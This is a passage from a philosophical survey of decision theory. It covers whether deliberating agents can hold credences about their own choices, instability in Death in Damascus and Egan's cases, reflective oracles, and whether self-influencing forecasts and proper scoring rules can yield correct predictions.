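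Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, questions other steps. A rational person needn't be certain that she is rational. Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which option is rational, and finding that out is a large part of deliberation. Hájek also denies that an option becomes unavailable when she is certain she won't take it. A diner who is sure she will order red wine can still order white.

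Levi complained that Rabinowicz had misreported his conclusion. He had never claimed that option-credences were incoherent. He accepts that a person can have both credences and betting rates for her options, but he thinks she shouldn't use the same numbers for both. He had always meant his argument to depend on identifying probabilities with betting rates, but he conceded that he hadn't said so explicitly. His position is closer to Rabinowicz's than their titles suggest, since both deny that bets on a current option reveal how likely the person thinks she is to choose it. They still disagree about whether a probability that she can't bet on is worth having.

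### Are option-credences any use?

Spohn had a simpler argument, which Levi shares. A person chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is, so its probability has no use in the decision. Neither the EDT nor the CDT formula weights an act's value by P(*a*). Levi calls option-credences a "useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation.

But a probability that isn't in the formula can still affect the result, as the pauper's *c* does under CDT. Joyce says nothing in CDT forces agents to predict their own acts. That is true of Newcomb's problem, where dominance determines the choice, but the pauper has no dominant option. Some versions of CDT use option-credences to settle choices in which each option looks worse as the agent becomes surer of taking it.

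Rabinowicz adds that the diner may have had a well-founded probability for red wine that morning. Sitting down to choose gives her no evidence against it, so it is unclear why she should discard it. Keeping it might also save her time, because she needn't think hard about an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose. Spohn replied privately that decision theory isn't a theory of how people deliberate. This is a fair answer to the point about saving time, but it doesn't address the pauper example.

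Hájek thinks option-credences have many theoretical roles. In Skyrms's model, for example, deliberating largely consists of updating them. Game theorists also use them. In his 1987 argument for correlated equilibrium, in which players' choices may be statistically dependent, Robert Aumann assumes that all players start with the same probabilities for everyone's acts, including their own.

Hájek also gives examples to show how natural option-credences are. While she is choosing, the diner can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and that she is more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. Or suppose someone studies the circumstances of an unnamed person and estimates what that person will choose, then discovers that he is that person. It would be odd if the discovery made his estimate disappear.

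### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce argues that deliberation requires beliefs about what one will decide. As a person comes to see option A as better than option B, she becomes more confident that she will decide on A, and when she is certain of it, she has decided. She also believes that deciding on A will cause her to do it, and without this belief she couldn't see the act as fully under her control.

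This looks like wishful thinking, since she becomes confident she will do A because she likes A. Joyce's answer draws on the philosopher David Velleman's idea of "epistemic freedom". Wanting sunshine doesn't entitle anyone to believe the sun will shine tomorrow. But suppose a person knows that believing she will take the train would lead her to take it, and that believing she won't would lead her not to. Whichever she believes, the belief will be true, and having it gives her evidence that it is true. So she may adopt either belief, whatever her earlier evidence suggested. Joyce thinks beliefs about one's own decisions are like this.

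An agent's forecasts of her own current choice are therefore odd, because their accuracy doesn't come from a record of her past choices, and such a record needn't constrain them. Joyce later called this the evidential autonomy thesis. It covers only acts she is deliberating about now and thinks depend entirely on her decision.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, point out that self-fulfilment can't fully explain why a person may set aside evidence about her own decision before she has made it. Imagine a coin with "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed face up. But if we know that the coin is biased, we still can't ignore the bias when we predict the toss.

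Velleman's freedom also doesn't extend to what the choice is evidence about. If a player decides to take one box and still trusts the predictor's 99% record, she becomes 99% sure that the box is full, but her belief doesn't fill it. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that the evidence an agent creates about her own act can outweigh any earlier correlation between acts and states, which makes Newcomb problems counterexamples to EDT. A defender of EDT can reply that a predictor who modelled the player's deliberation would have foreseen her decision, so the correlation remains.

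### Transparency

Liu and Price base their explanation on what philosophers call the transparency of one's own mind. If a friend asks a woman whether she believed yesterday that it would rain today, she searches her memory. But if he asks whether she believes it is raining now, she looks out of the window and answers the question about her belief by answering one about the weather.

The philosopher Richard Moran, whom they follow, distinguishes two ways of coming to know one's own mind. A person can gather evidence about herself as she would about someone else, which is the theoretical way, or she can make up her mind about the matter in question and so learn what she thinks, which is the deliberative way. The same distinction applies to action, where she normally answers "What am I going to do?" by considering what there is most reason to do.

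*Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price's companion paper, describes a guest house owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by forecasting. After a week of wrong forecasts, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. The second question now just repeats the first. Liu and Price think this is because the guest is responsible for the choice and has to answer by making it, not just because he can attend to only so much before breakfast.

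This would also explain why an onlooker can forecast the choice when the chooser can't, even though the chooser knows more about herself than the onlooker does. The chooser can know what she will do, but she comes to know it by deciding.

Liu and Price use the example of a detective to answer Hájek's worry that credences would vanish and reappear. Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it. She has since found new evidence and is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, and she doesn't yet have a new figure. But the evidence gives her a reason to suspend the old one, whereas the diner who opens the wine list may have learned nothing new. Liu and Price rely on transparency to address this difference.

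Transparency seems to show how people normally answer the question of what they will do, but not that they lack a prediction. Howard Sobel remarked to Rabinowicz that if someone interrupts our deliberation to ask what we will do, we find we already had an opinion. Liu and Price could say that the interruption moved us onto the theoretical path. Whether we had the opinion all along then depends partly on whether a credence has to be in use to count as one.

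### A weaker claim about evidence

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova argues that deliberation doesn't destroy option-credences but changes how people should use them. She compares two would-be marathon runners. One has a place in the race but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. The other would certainly train but has only a 30% chance of getting a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But Vavova thinks the first runner should regard her 30% differently when deciding whether to run, because keeping to the training is up to her. If she simply bet against herself, she would be treating something under her control as though it weren't.

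Vavova doesn't want the first runner to ignore her record, which shows that the training will be hard and that she may need support. Planning for an expected failure requires some attitude towards its probability, though how to plan for it is a separate question. Vavova tentatively suggests that the runner might be more confident of success than the known chance warrants, or might treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds.

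The suggestion of extra confidence is hard to accept. If 100 people with this record each became 60% confident, and 30 of them ran, they would have been twice as confident as they should have been. The example also concerns choices about training over the following months, which Levi already allows a person to predict. It supports Vavova's claim that evidence about oneself matters in planning, but it doesn't settle whether someone can assign a probability to the choice she is making now.

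### How much of the dispute is verbal?

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Frank Ramsey, who developed the theory of probability as degree of belief in the 1920s, distinguished propositions whose truth we are trying to discover from those "within our power to make true or false". Those who follow him say that beliefs respond to evidence, so a half-formed intention isn't a belief. Joyce says that an intention includes a special, self-fulfilling belief. Both sides agree that someone making a choice needn't base it on earlier evidence about what she will do. Joyce also agrees that "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is bad reasoning.

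Liu and Price also imagine a digital assistant that predicts its owner's choices from her history. Here too, whether the agent has option-credences while deliberating depends on what we choose to call an agent. The person and her phone, counted as one agent, have them, but the person alone may not.

But the owner can read her phone, and the question of how she may use its forecast is not just about words. Suppose the pauper's phone reliably gives an 80% chance that he will buy armour. If he uses this figure as *c*, buying is worth 9.8 under CDT and not buying is worth 3.8. If the phone gives 10%, the values are 9.1 and 10.1, so under CDT he should keep his money. Followers of Levi would tell him to leave the figure out of his calculation. Those who accept option-credences would say that leaving it out ignores evidence about whether his survival depends on the armour.

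Transparency gives him a good reason not to buy armour just because the phone predicts that he will. It gives him less reason to ignore what the forecast indicates about facts he can't control. Using the forecast is still risky, because the figure may no longer be right once he has acted on it.

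## What should you choose when every forecast of your choice argues against it?

Under CDT, the pauper should buy armour if he already thinks it likely enough that he will. In other problems, an option looks worse the surer someone is that he will choose it. The usual example comes from a story at least as old as the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo overnight. The next day Death knocks on his door there and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

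Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned the story into a decision problem by telling the man how Death works. Death fills in his appointment book weeks ahead, using very reliable predictions. The man dies if the book lists the city he is in the next day, and otherwise he lives. Nothing he does now can change the book. But if he expects to ride to Aleppo, he should expect the book to list Aleppo, which is a reason to stay in Damascus. If he expects to stay, he has the same kind of reason to leave. Which city is better depends on the book's entry, so a dominance argument can't settle the choice as it does in Newcomb's problem.

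### An uneven version

Suppose the man values survival at 1,000 and avoiding the journey to Aleppo at 100, and Death predicts his choice correctly 99% of the time, whichever city he chooses.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| He stays in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| He goes to Aleppo | 900 | −100 |

Let *x* be his option-credence for going to Aleppo, assuming against Levi that he can use one while deliberating. Death is in Aleppo if the man goes there and Death was right, or if the man stays and Death was wrong. The probability of this, *q*, is

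*q* = 0.99*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.01 + 0.98*x*

The CDT values are then

staying: 1,000*q*

going: 900(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 900 − 1,000*q*

The two cities are equally good when *q* is 0.45, which makes *x* about 0.449. If he is less sure than that of going, he should go, and if he is surer, he should stay. (If the journey cost nothing, the balance point would be exactly one half.)

Suppose he starts out 20% sure that he will go. Then *q* is 0.206, going is worth 694 and staying is worth 206. Noticing this should make him more confident that he will go, which changes *q*, so he has to compare the cities again. Skyrms's deliberational dynamics, which he also applied to Newcomb's problem, models this process step by step. It mainly requires that the agent's revisions "seek the good". With two options, this means that he shifts his forecast towards whichever currently looks better and leaves it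 unchanged if they tie.

That leaves open how far he shifts his forecast. The table shows three men who all start at 20%. The first changes his forecast by 2.5 percentage points for every 100 percentage points by which one city is better than the other, the second by 7.5 and the third by 11.

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Small steps (2.5) | Larger steps (7.5) | Very large steps (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
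| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After one revision | 32% | 57% | 74% |
| After two | 38% | 39% | 12% |
| After three | 42% | 47% | 83% |
| After four | 43% | 44% | 0.4% |

The second man overshoots because he decides how far to shift his forecast by comparing the cities at his old forecast, and that comparison goes out of date partway through the shift. He still settles down, since each error is about half the size of the last. The third man's errors grow until he swings between certainty that he will stay and near-certainty that he will go. With these payoffs, overshooting begins at about 5 percentage points per 100, and the errors start to grow at about 10.

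Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that someone who revised his forecast continuously would never overshoot the balance point, because the difference in how good the cities look shrinks to nothing as he approaches it. Someone who revises in separate steps can still be sure of reaching it if he responds less strongly as he goes on. The back-and-forth that makes the problem seem hopeless therefore comes from large jumps, such as going straight from "Aleppo looks better" to "so I will certainly go to Aleppo".

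### Acts that still look best once chosen

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, proposed a test for cases in which choosing an act is evidence about the state of the world. The agent imagines having decided on an act and asks whether it still looks best given that decision. If it does, the act is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes passes this test, but taking one box fails. A player who is sure she will take only the opaque box is also nearly sure that it is full, so taking both looks $1,000 better.

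Neither city passes, because whichever one the man is certain he will choose, the other is worth more. If he is certain he will go to Aleppo, going is worth −90 and staying is worth 990. If he is certain he will stay, staying is worth 10 and going is worth 890.

The philosopher William Harper pointed out that a random choice can look no worse than the alternatives once you predict you'll make it, even when every definite choice looks worse. In the uneven version, the man could use a device that sends him to Aleppo with a probability of 44.9%. Once he knows that he will use it, he thinks there is a 45% chance that Death is in Aleppo. Going to either city is then worth 450, and so is using the device, so no option looks better than the device. But if he sees that the device has picked Aleppo, he becomes 99% sure that Death is there and wants to stay in Damascus. The device therefore helps only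 if he can't back out after seeing the result.

The man's choice also depends on whether Death can foresee what the device will do. If he can't, tossing a fair coin gives the man an even chance of surviving and an average of 450, when the most he could otherwise average is 10. He should obviously toss it, but that gives him a way to escape the predictor. Nozick ruled out this escape in Newcomb's problem by having the predictor leave the box empty for people who toss coins. Paul Weirich ruled it out here by supposing that Death would notice any randomising and come for the man wherever he was. Armendt thinks a ban like this restricts the man's options from outside, but warns that adding options to a problem isn't the same as solving it.

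### What the balance point permits

A man whose forecast has reached 44.9% has no reason to change it, but he still has to decide where to spend the next day. Philosophers disagree about which choices are permissible given that forecast.

In *No Regrets* (2007), Frank Arntzenius proposes that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting her decision, and he uses this principle against evidential decision theory (EDT). A woman facing Newcomb's problem types her choice into a computer and will see what the boxes contain before the choice is carried out. Under EDT she types "one box", yet she knows that whatever she sees, she will then think taking both boxes would have been better.

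CDT does better on a weak version of this principle. Arntzenius proves that, under suitable conditions, the value a follower of CDT gives to an act now equals the average of the values she expects to give it after learning more. The man at the balance point meets this standard. He values going at 450. There is a 44.9% chance that he will find himself going and value it at −90, and a 55.1% chance that he will find himself staying and value it at 890, which averages to 450. In the same two cases he will value staying at 990 and 10, which also averages to 450. But he is still certain to regret his choice, because whichever he does, he will wish he had done the other.

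Arntzenius therefore treats instability as a real problem for CDT. According to Armendt, he solves it by requiring a rational person to be at the balance point from the beginning, and he regards the step-by-step process as only "a crutch" for seeing that such a point exists. He also holds that acting while 44.9% sure of going is the same as performing a random act with a 44.9% chance of going, so the man needs no randomizing device. This spares the man regret while he is choosing, though presumably not once he sees where he is heading. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases the proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

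Joyce derives the balance point from the rule that a person should use any freely available, relevant information before deciding. Each round of deliberation gives the man new information about what he will do, and so about the book, until his forecast stops changing. His beliefs are not good enough to guide his choice until then. By then both cities are equally good and he may pick either, though Joyce accepts that he will regret his choice.

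Armendt thinks CDT needs neither addition. At every moment, CDT gives the man a ranking based on his current beliefs, and he should act on the ranking he has when deliberation ends. If the last camel leaves while he is still only 20% sure of going, he should be on it. Thinking takes time, so stopping before the balance point can be sensible, and a theory that allowed only choices made at that point would rule this out. The balance point can also be hard to find when the payoffs are uneven. Armendt's practical advice, which he thinks Arntzenius and Joyce could also accept, is to recognise where the deliberation is heading and "just pick".

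That advice is harder to follow in the uneven problem than it looks. Suppose the man knows that when he just picks, he is equally likely to choose either option. Then his forecast of going to Aleppo should be 50%, not 44.9%. At 50%, staying is worth 500 and going only 400, so the options are no longer tied and he has a reason to stay. To keep the tie, he has to expect to break ties in favour of Aleppo exactly 44.9% of the time, though a tie gives him no reason to prefer those odds to any others. His forecast stays correct, as a fixed point must, only if something makes him choose at that rate. Armendt sets aside how equilibrium beliefs are connected with the option a person takes. Arntzenius at least specifies the odds, which is an advantage for anyone who knows his own habits, while someone with no idea how he breaks ties can pick freely.

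Reaching the balance point doesn't help the man survive, either. If Death can foresee even random choices, 99 in 100 people who reach it die, and their average outcome is −35 because some of them also pay for the journey. Yet under CDT, both cities are still worth 450. Suppose someone offers the man a ticket that costs 1 and pays 10 if he survives. Under CDT he should buy it, because he gives staying a 45% chance of saving him and going a 55% chance, but 99 in 100 buyers lose their money.

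Under EDT, staying is worth 10 and going is worth −90, so the man should stay, and this answer is stable. An Alignment Forum wiki entry, *Death in Damascus*, describes staying as accepting that he is doomed in either city and spending his last days more comfortably. FDT gives the same answer if Death made his prediction by working through the man's decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues for FDT over both CDT and EDT, citing the instability of the traditional solutions.

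The wiki entry adds that an updateless agent would want to know how Death chooses whom to warn. Suppose a man will die if he stays in Damascus, but if warned would flee to Aleppo and survive. Death can't give him a true warning. How a person responds to warnings may therefore affect whether he receives one, much as a policy of refusing blackmail affects who gets threatened.

### The Psychopath Button

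In Death in Damascus, the man does badly in either city, but Andy Egan's 2007 cases give the agent one safe option. In the best-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them but would much rather live alongside them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10, his own death at −90, and not pressing at 0. Suppose also that 95% of people who press are psychopaths, compared with 1% of people who don't. If Paul is sure he won't press, he is 99% sure he isn't a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9, and under CDT he should press. If he is sure he will press, pressing is worth −85. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), which defends CDT, calls this the most prominent of the extreme cases of instability, because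 CDT seems to recommend an act that will almost certainly kill the agent.

Armendt replies to a similar case from Egan, in which a woman is considering shooting a rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She knows that a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, so most people who shoot miss. She doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit. Under CDT, she should therefore shoot. Egan objects that it is irrational to choose an option that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

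According to Armendt, Egan takes CDT's advice for the woman's initial beliefs and applies it after those beliefs have changed. Once she confidently expects to miss, she should refrain under CDT. He adds that Egan's intuition comes from taking one step of deliberation and then stopping for no stated reason. If the woman took another step, she would notice that people who refrain usually lack the lesion, and shooting would look better again.

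This answers the objection that CDT recommends options that people expect, when they choose, to turn out worse. It is a less satisfying answer in Paul's case. His balance point is about 9.6% confidence that he will press, where pressing and not pressing are both worth 0. On Joyce's account he may then pick either, though 95% of the people who pick the button die. On Arntzenius's account he presses 9.6% of the time, so about nine in every 100 people like him press and die, while fewer than one presses and lives to benefit. Someone who never presses loses nothing. EDT values pressing at −85, so it recommends not pressing, which most people find obviously right.

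Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that these cases add nothing to the existing argument against CDT, so if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute the theory, the button doesn't either. He seems right about the structure of the cases. A follower of CDT who isn't troubled that two-boxers leave with less money has already decided not to count what an act indicates but doesn't cause, and pressing the button would indicate that Paul is a psychopath without making him one. But people undecided about Newcomb's problem may reasonably find that Paul's case helps them decide.

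Bales (2020) defends CDT by arguing that Egan's objection fails if the options decision theory evaluates are intentions rather than acts, and if a common view of intentions is correct.

Replacing CDT with a more stable theory also has a drawback. Suppose two umbrellas are equally good on dry days. If your choice doesn't affect the weather, it seems that it should depend only on how the umbrellas compare on wet days. This is an instance of a "sure thing" principle, which CDT satisfies. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* argues that, given some minimal assumptions, the principle produces unstable choices. If so, a theory that avoids instability has to give up either this harmless-looking principle or one of those assumptions.

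### Choices that reinforce themselves

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) examine theories on which what a person should do, given his beliefs, sometimes depends on what he believes he will do. Death in Damascus is self-frustrating because believing he will choose either city counts against choosing it. The pauper's choice is self-reinforcing. His options tie when he is 20% confident that he will buy armour. If he starts slightly above that, he becomes surer that he will buy it, which makes buying look better still. If he starts slightly below, the same process leads him not to buy it.

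In problems like this, the outcome depends on the starting forecast. The woman in Hoboken, who could find $10 at home or $15 in Secaucus, stays if she starts out more than 60% sure that the predictor left the money in Hoboken, and takes the bus if she is less sure than that. Both acts are ratifiable, and with a reliable predictor she usually finds the money wherever she goes, but she gets $5 less by staying.

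It seems wrong for $5 to depend on a first guess. A follower of CDT can answer that the guess may be well founded. If the woman has good evidence that the money is in Hoboken, such as a glimpse of the predictor on her street, she would be foolish to leave. This answer is weaker if she began at 75% only because she thought of herself as someone who stays at home. Joyce allows a person to set aside such evidence about a decision she is still making, so it may seem that she could start again with a lower forecast and end up in Secaucus with $15.

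However, under CDT she can't do this in order to get the extra $5. The predictor has already left the money somewhere, and changing her forecast won't move it. Adopting the belief that she will take the bus so that the money will be in Secaucus is like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. She can get the better result only by luck. A follower of EDT would compare the two conditional values and get on the bus.

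### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

Game theorists found something much like the man's balance point without considering anyone's forecast of himself. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium, because whoever loses would have done better by switching. If each player chooses heads half the time, neither can gain by changing only her own odds. A choice made with fixed odds is called a mixed strategy.

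Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, connect this with ratifiability, which they call self-ratification. Suppose the players can predict each other accurately. If the first player chooses heads, that is evidence that the second foresaw it and chose tails, so the first player would rather have chosen tails. Heads therefore fails the test, and tails fails for the same reason. Tossing a coin passes, as it does in Damascus, because a player can rationally leave her choice to chance only if the possible results look equally good to her, which happens only when the opponent's odds are right.

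In the uneven version of Death in Damascus, treating Death as a player who can go to either city and cares only about catching the man gives the man slightly different odds than treating Death as a predictor with a fixed error rate. If the man goes to Aleppo 44.9% of the time, a Death who can choose does best to wait in Damascus every day, and the man should then go to Aleppo. In the only Nash equilibrium, Death goes to Aleppo 45% of the time, which makes the man indifferent, and the man goes there 50% of the time, which makes Death indifferent. The man's condition for indifference is the same as before, but his own odds now depend on what Death wants instead of how often Death is right. In the even version both methods give 50%, which makes them look more alike than they are.

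Fallenstein and colleagues also show how agents that reason by CDT could arrive at such odds. Two programs that each predict the other by running its code will loop forever. In matching pennies, no pair of outputs would be consistent if both programs were fully predictable. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore give the programs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs with access to the same oracle will do. A program can ask whether another program outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number *p*. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly *p*, in which case it may answer at random.

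The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it will output 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". A definite "yes" or "no" would be false. But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

An agent with two possible acts asks the oracle which has the higher expected utility, and performs that one. If they tie, the oracle answers at random and the agent follows the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that if several such agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions in this consistent way. For any Nash equilibrium of the game, there is also an oracle that leads the agents to play it.

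The advice to "just pick" leaves out how to break a tie. Here the oracle breaks ties for the agents, with odds that keep the options tied. But if a game has several equilibria, the agents play whichever one their oracle happens to produce. Their own reasoning doesn't determine which one, just as CDT doesn't determine which forecast the woman in Hoboken should start from.

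## When can a forecast that you will read come true?

The man in Damascus makes his own forecast and revises it in private. But people also read forecasts that others make of their choices, and a forecaster who wants to be right then has to allow for the reader's reaction. Suppose an app tells its users each morning how likely they are to go running that day. Let *p* be the probability the app shows and *f*(*p*) the probability that the user runs after seeing it. The forecast is correct if the two are equal:

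*f*(*p*) = *p*

A correct forecast is therefore a fixed point, and whether one exists depends on how the user reacts.

One user runs less often when the app shows a higher chance that she will run. She runs on 90% of the mornings when it shows 0% and on 30% of the mornings when it shows 100%. Her *f*(*p*) is 0.9 − 0.6*p*. Setting this equal to *p* gives 1.6*p* = 0.9, so the only correct forecast is 56.25%. A second user, a contrarian, runs only if the app shows less than 50%, and a third, a conformist, runs only if it shows at least 50%.

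| The app shows | Chance that the user who eases off runs | Chance that the contrarian runs | Chance that the conformist runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| 100% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Correct forecasts | 56.25% | none | 0% and 100% |

Every forecast that the contrarian reads is self-defeating, because her reaction makes it wrong. For the conformist, forecasts of 0% and 100% are both self-fulfilling.

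### Why small reactions to small changes are enough

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a published forecast can be correct even though people react to it. In the same year, Herbert Simon gave a similar proof for election polls. Both proofs assume that the predicted quantity has upper and lower limits and that the reaction is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps.

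For a single probability, the proof is short. When *p* is 0, *f*(*p*) can't be below *p*, and when *p* is 1, it can't be above *p*. If *f* has no jumps, it must therefore equal *p* somewhere from 0 to 1. With more than two possible outcomes, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to more dimensions. A correct forecast can exist even when *f* has a jump. The conformist's *f* jumps at 50%, and she still has two correct forecasts. But the contrarian's *f* jumps from above *p* to below it without ever equalling it.

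The theorem applies better to crowds than to individuals. If someone always reacts to the same forecast in the same way, her *f* can only be 0 or 1, so it is continuous only if she ignores the forecast. Suppose instead that 1,000 drivers each use the coast road only if the forecast share of traffic there is below a personal limit, and that these limits are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each driver switches as abruptly as the contrarian, but the share who use the road is about 1 − *p*, so a forecast of 50% is correct. Some critics objected that Simon should not have treated numbers of voters as continuous. The resulting error is negligible in a large electorate, but the objection is decisive for a single voter.

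A contrarian can make a correct forecast possible again by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to run whenever the app shows exactly 50%. Then *f*(0.5) = 0.5, much as random answers kept the reflective oracle consistent. The odds have to match the threshold, so if she switched at 30%, she would need to run 30% of the time when the app showed 30%. She might also randomise unintentionally if she hesitates near the threshold. Suppose her chance of running falls steadily from 100% when the app shows 49% to zero when it shows 51%. A forecast of 50% is again correct, but if the app shows 50.5%, she runs only 25% of the time.

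A correct forecast may also be hard to find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know people's whole reaction to the forecast, including how much they believe it. If the user who eases off gave the app half as much attention, her *f*(*p*) would be 0.9 − 0.3*p* and the correct forecast would be 69.2%. If the app still showed 56.25%, she would run 73.1% of the time.

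Palacio-Vera studies groups whose members revise their expectations after each mistake. Some members are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and some are "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In groups with enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct secret one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast completely, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct secret one isn't, because the announcement tells them all what to expect.

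Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved markets, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### The paradox of predictability

Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. He imagined a predictor who knows all the relevant facts and laws and never miscalculates, and a person who has the same knowledge and abilities and wants to prove him wrong. Even if he keeps his prediction secret, she can work it out and do the opposite, which is the diagonal step applied to a human choice.

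In *Scriven on human unpredictability*, a reply first published in 1966, Lewis and Richardson (2009) object that the predictor and the person he is predicting can't both do enough calculation. To finish his prediction, he has to work through her reasoning, including her copy of his calculation. To finish that copy, she has to work through his calculation. Each may be able to outcalculate an opponent who does a fixed amount of work, but they can't both outcalculate each other.

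This reply doesn't help a predictor who has to announce the prediction, because the person then doesn't need to calculate anything. Ismael notes in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that a device that acts against any revealed prediction of its behaviour is physically possible even in a deterministic world. One example is a lamp that lights up when someone presses a button marked "it will stay dark" and stays dark when someone presses one marked "it will light up".

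Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, gives a version with a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. One subject, Bob, does the opposite of any prediction he sees. The machine is equally accurate about him as long as he doesn't see its prediction. The researchers then ask it what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

Three assumptions conflict: that the machine can always predict accurately, that Bob can always defy a prediction he sees, and that the researchers can run the experiment. In similar puzzles, people usually give up one of the first two. They conclude that no program can tell whether every other program will eventually stop, and that a time traveller can't kill his own grandfather. Askell thinks it would be unsatisfactory to deny that the experiment is possible, for example by supposing that the machine always breaks down. It seems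 better to accept that nobody can always predict a choice accurately when the prediction affects it, and Askell doubts that this should worry us much. Askell limits the claim to people who don't choose at random, which is necessary because Bob could make a forecast of 50% correct by tossing a coin.

The researchers can still predict Bob. If they write "he will do the opposite of what the screen shows" on a piece of paper and he doesn't read it, they will be right almost every time. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) similarly distinguish predictors outside the universe from predictors inside it. If the world is deterministic, an outside observer could in principle predict everything in it, but it doesn't follow that a predictor inside it could. A predictor inside the universe can also reveal a secret prediction by acting on it.

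Philosophers disagree about what this implies for free choice. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, uses the argument to defend the view that deterministic laws are compatible with one kind of freedom, the ability to act against any prediction one hears. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) replies that the paradox has no implications for the nature of determinism.

The argument does seem to remove the worry that if laws and past events determine what Bob does, they force him to do what the screen shows. But the lamp can defy predictions just as well, so being able to defy them can't be enough to make a choice free. It doesn't seem necessary either, since someone who reads that she will take $100 instead of $1, and takes the $100, chooses as freely as Bob does.

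### Why rewarding accuracy may not produce a correct forecast

Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster trying to get the best score may not give it. One common scoring rule is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecast doesn't influence the event, the expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. Scoring rules with this property are called "strictly proper".

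For the user who eases off, the expected loss is

*f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*² = 0.9 − 2.4*p* + 2.2*p*²

The expected loss is lowest when *p* is 2.4/4.4, or about 0.545, but the correct forecast is 0.5625. An app that minimised its expected loss would therefore show 54.5%, and she would run 57.3% of the time.

To see why, split the loss into two parts:

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*))

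The first part measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The second measures how hard the outcome is to predict, and is highest when the user is equally likely to run or stay at home. Showing slightly less than 56.25% makes her run more often, so she becomes slightly more predictable. The inaccuracy adds 0.0007 to the penalty, but the extra predictability subtracts 0.0014. A reader's comment on the online post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains the effect the same way.

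*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a general problem. ("Performative" predictions are ones that influence what they predict.) It proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a reaction whose only fixed point scores worse than some other forecast. If the reaction is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one. Under the Brier loss, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be best only if *f* is flat there or the fixed point is exactly 50%, since otherwise a small change in the forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

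They also bound the error. For yes-or-no forecasts under the Brier loss, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is at most the steepest slope of *f* times that forecast's distance from 50%. In the running example, this limit is 0.6 × 4.5, or 2.7 percentage points, which equals the actual gap.

When there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. But the stakes become very uneven, so an expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

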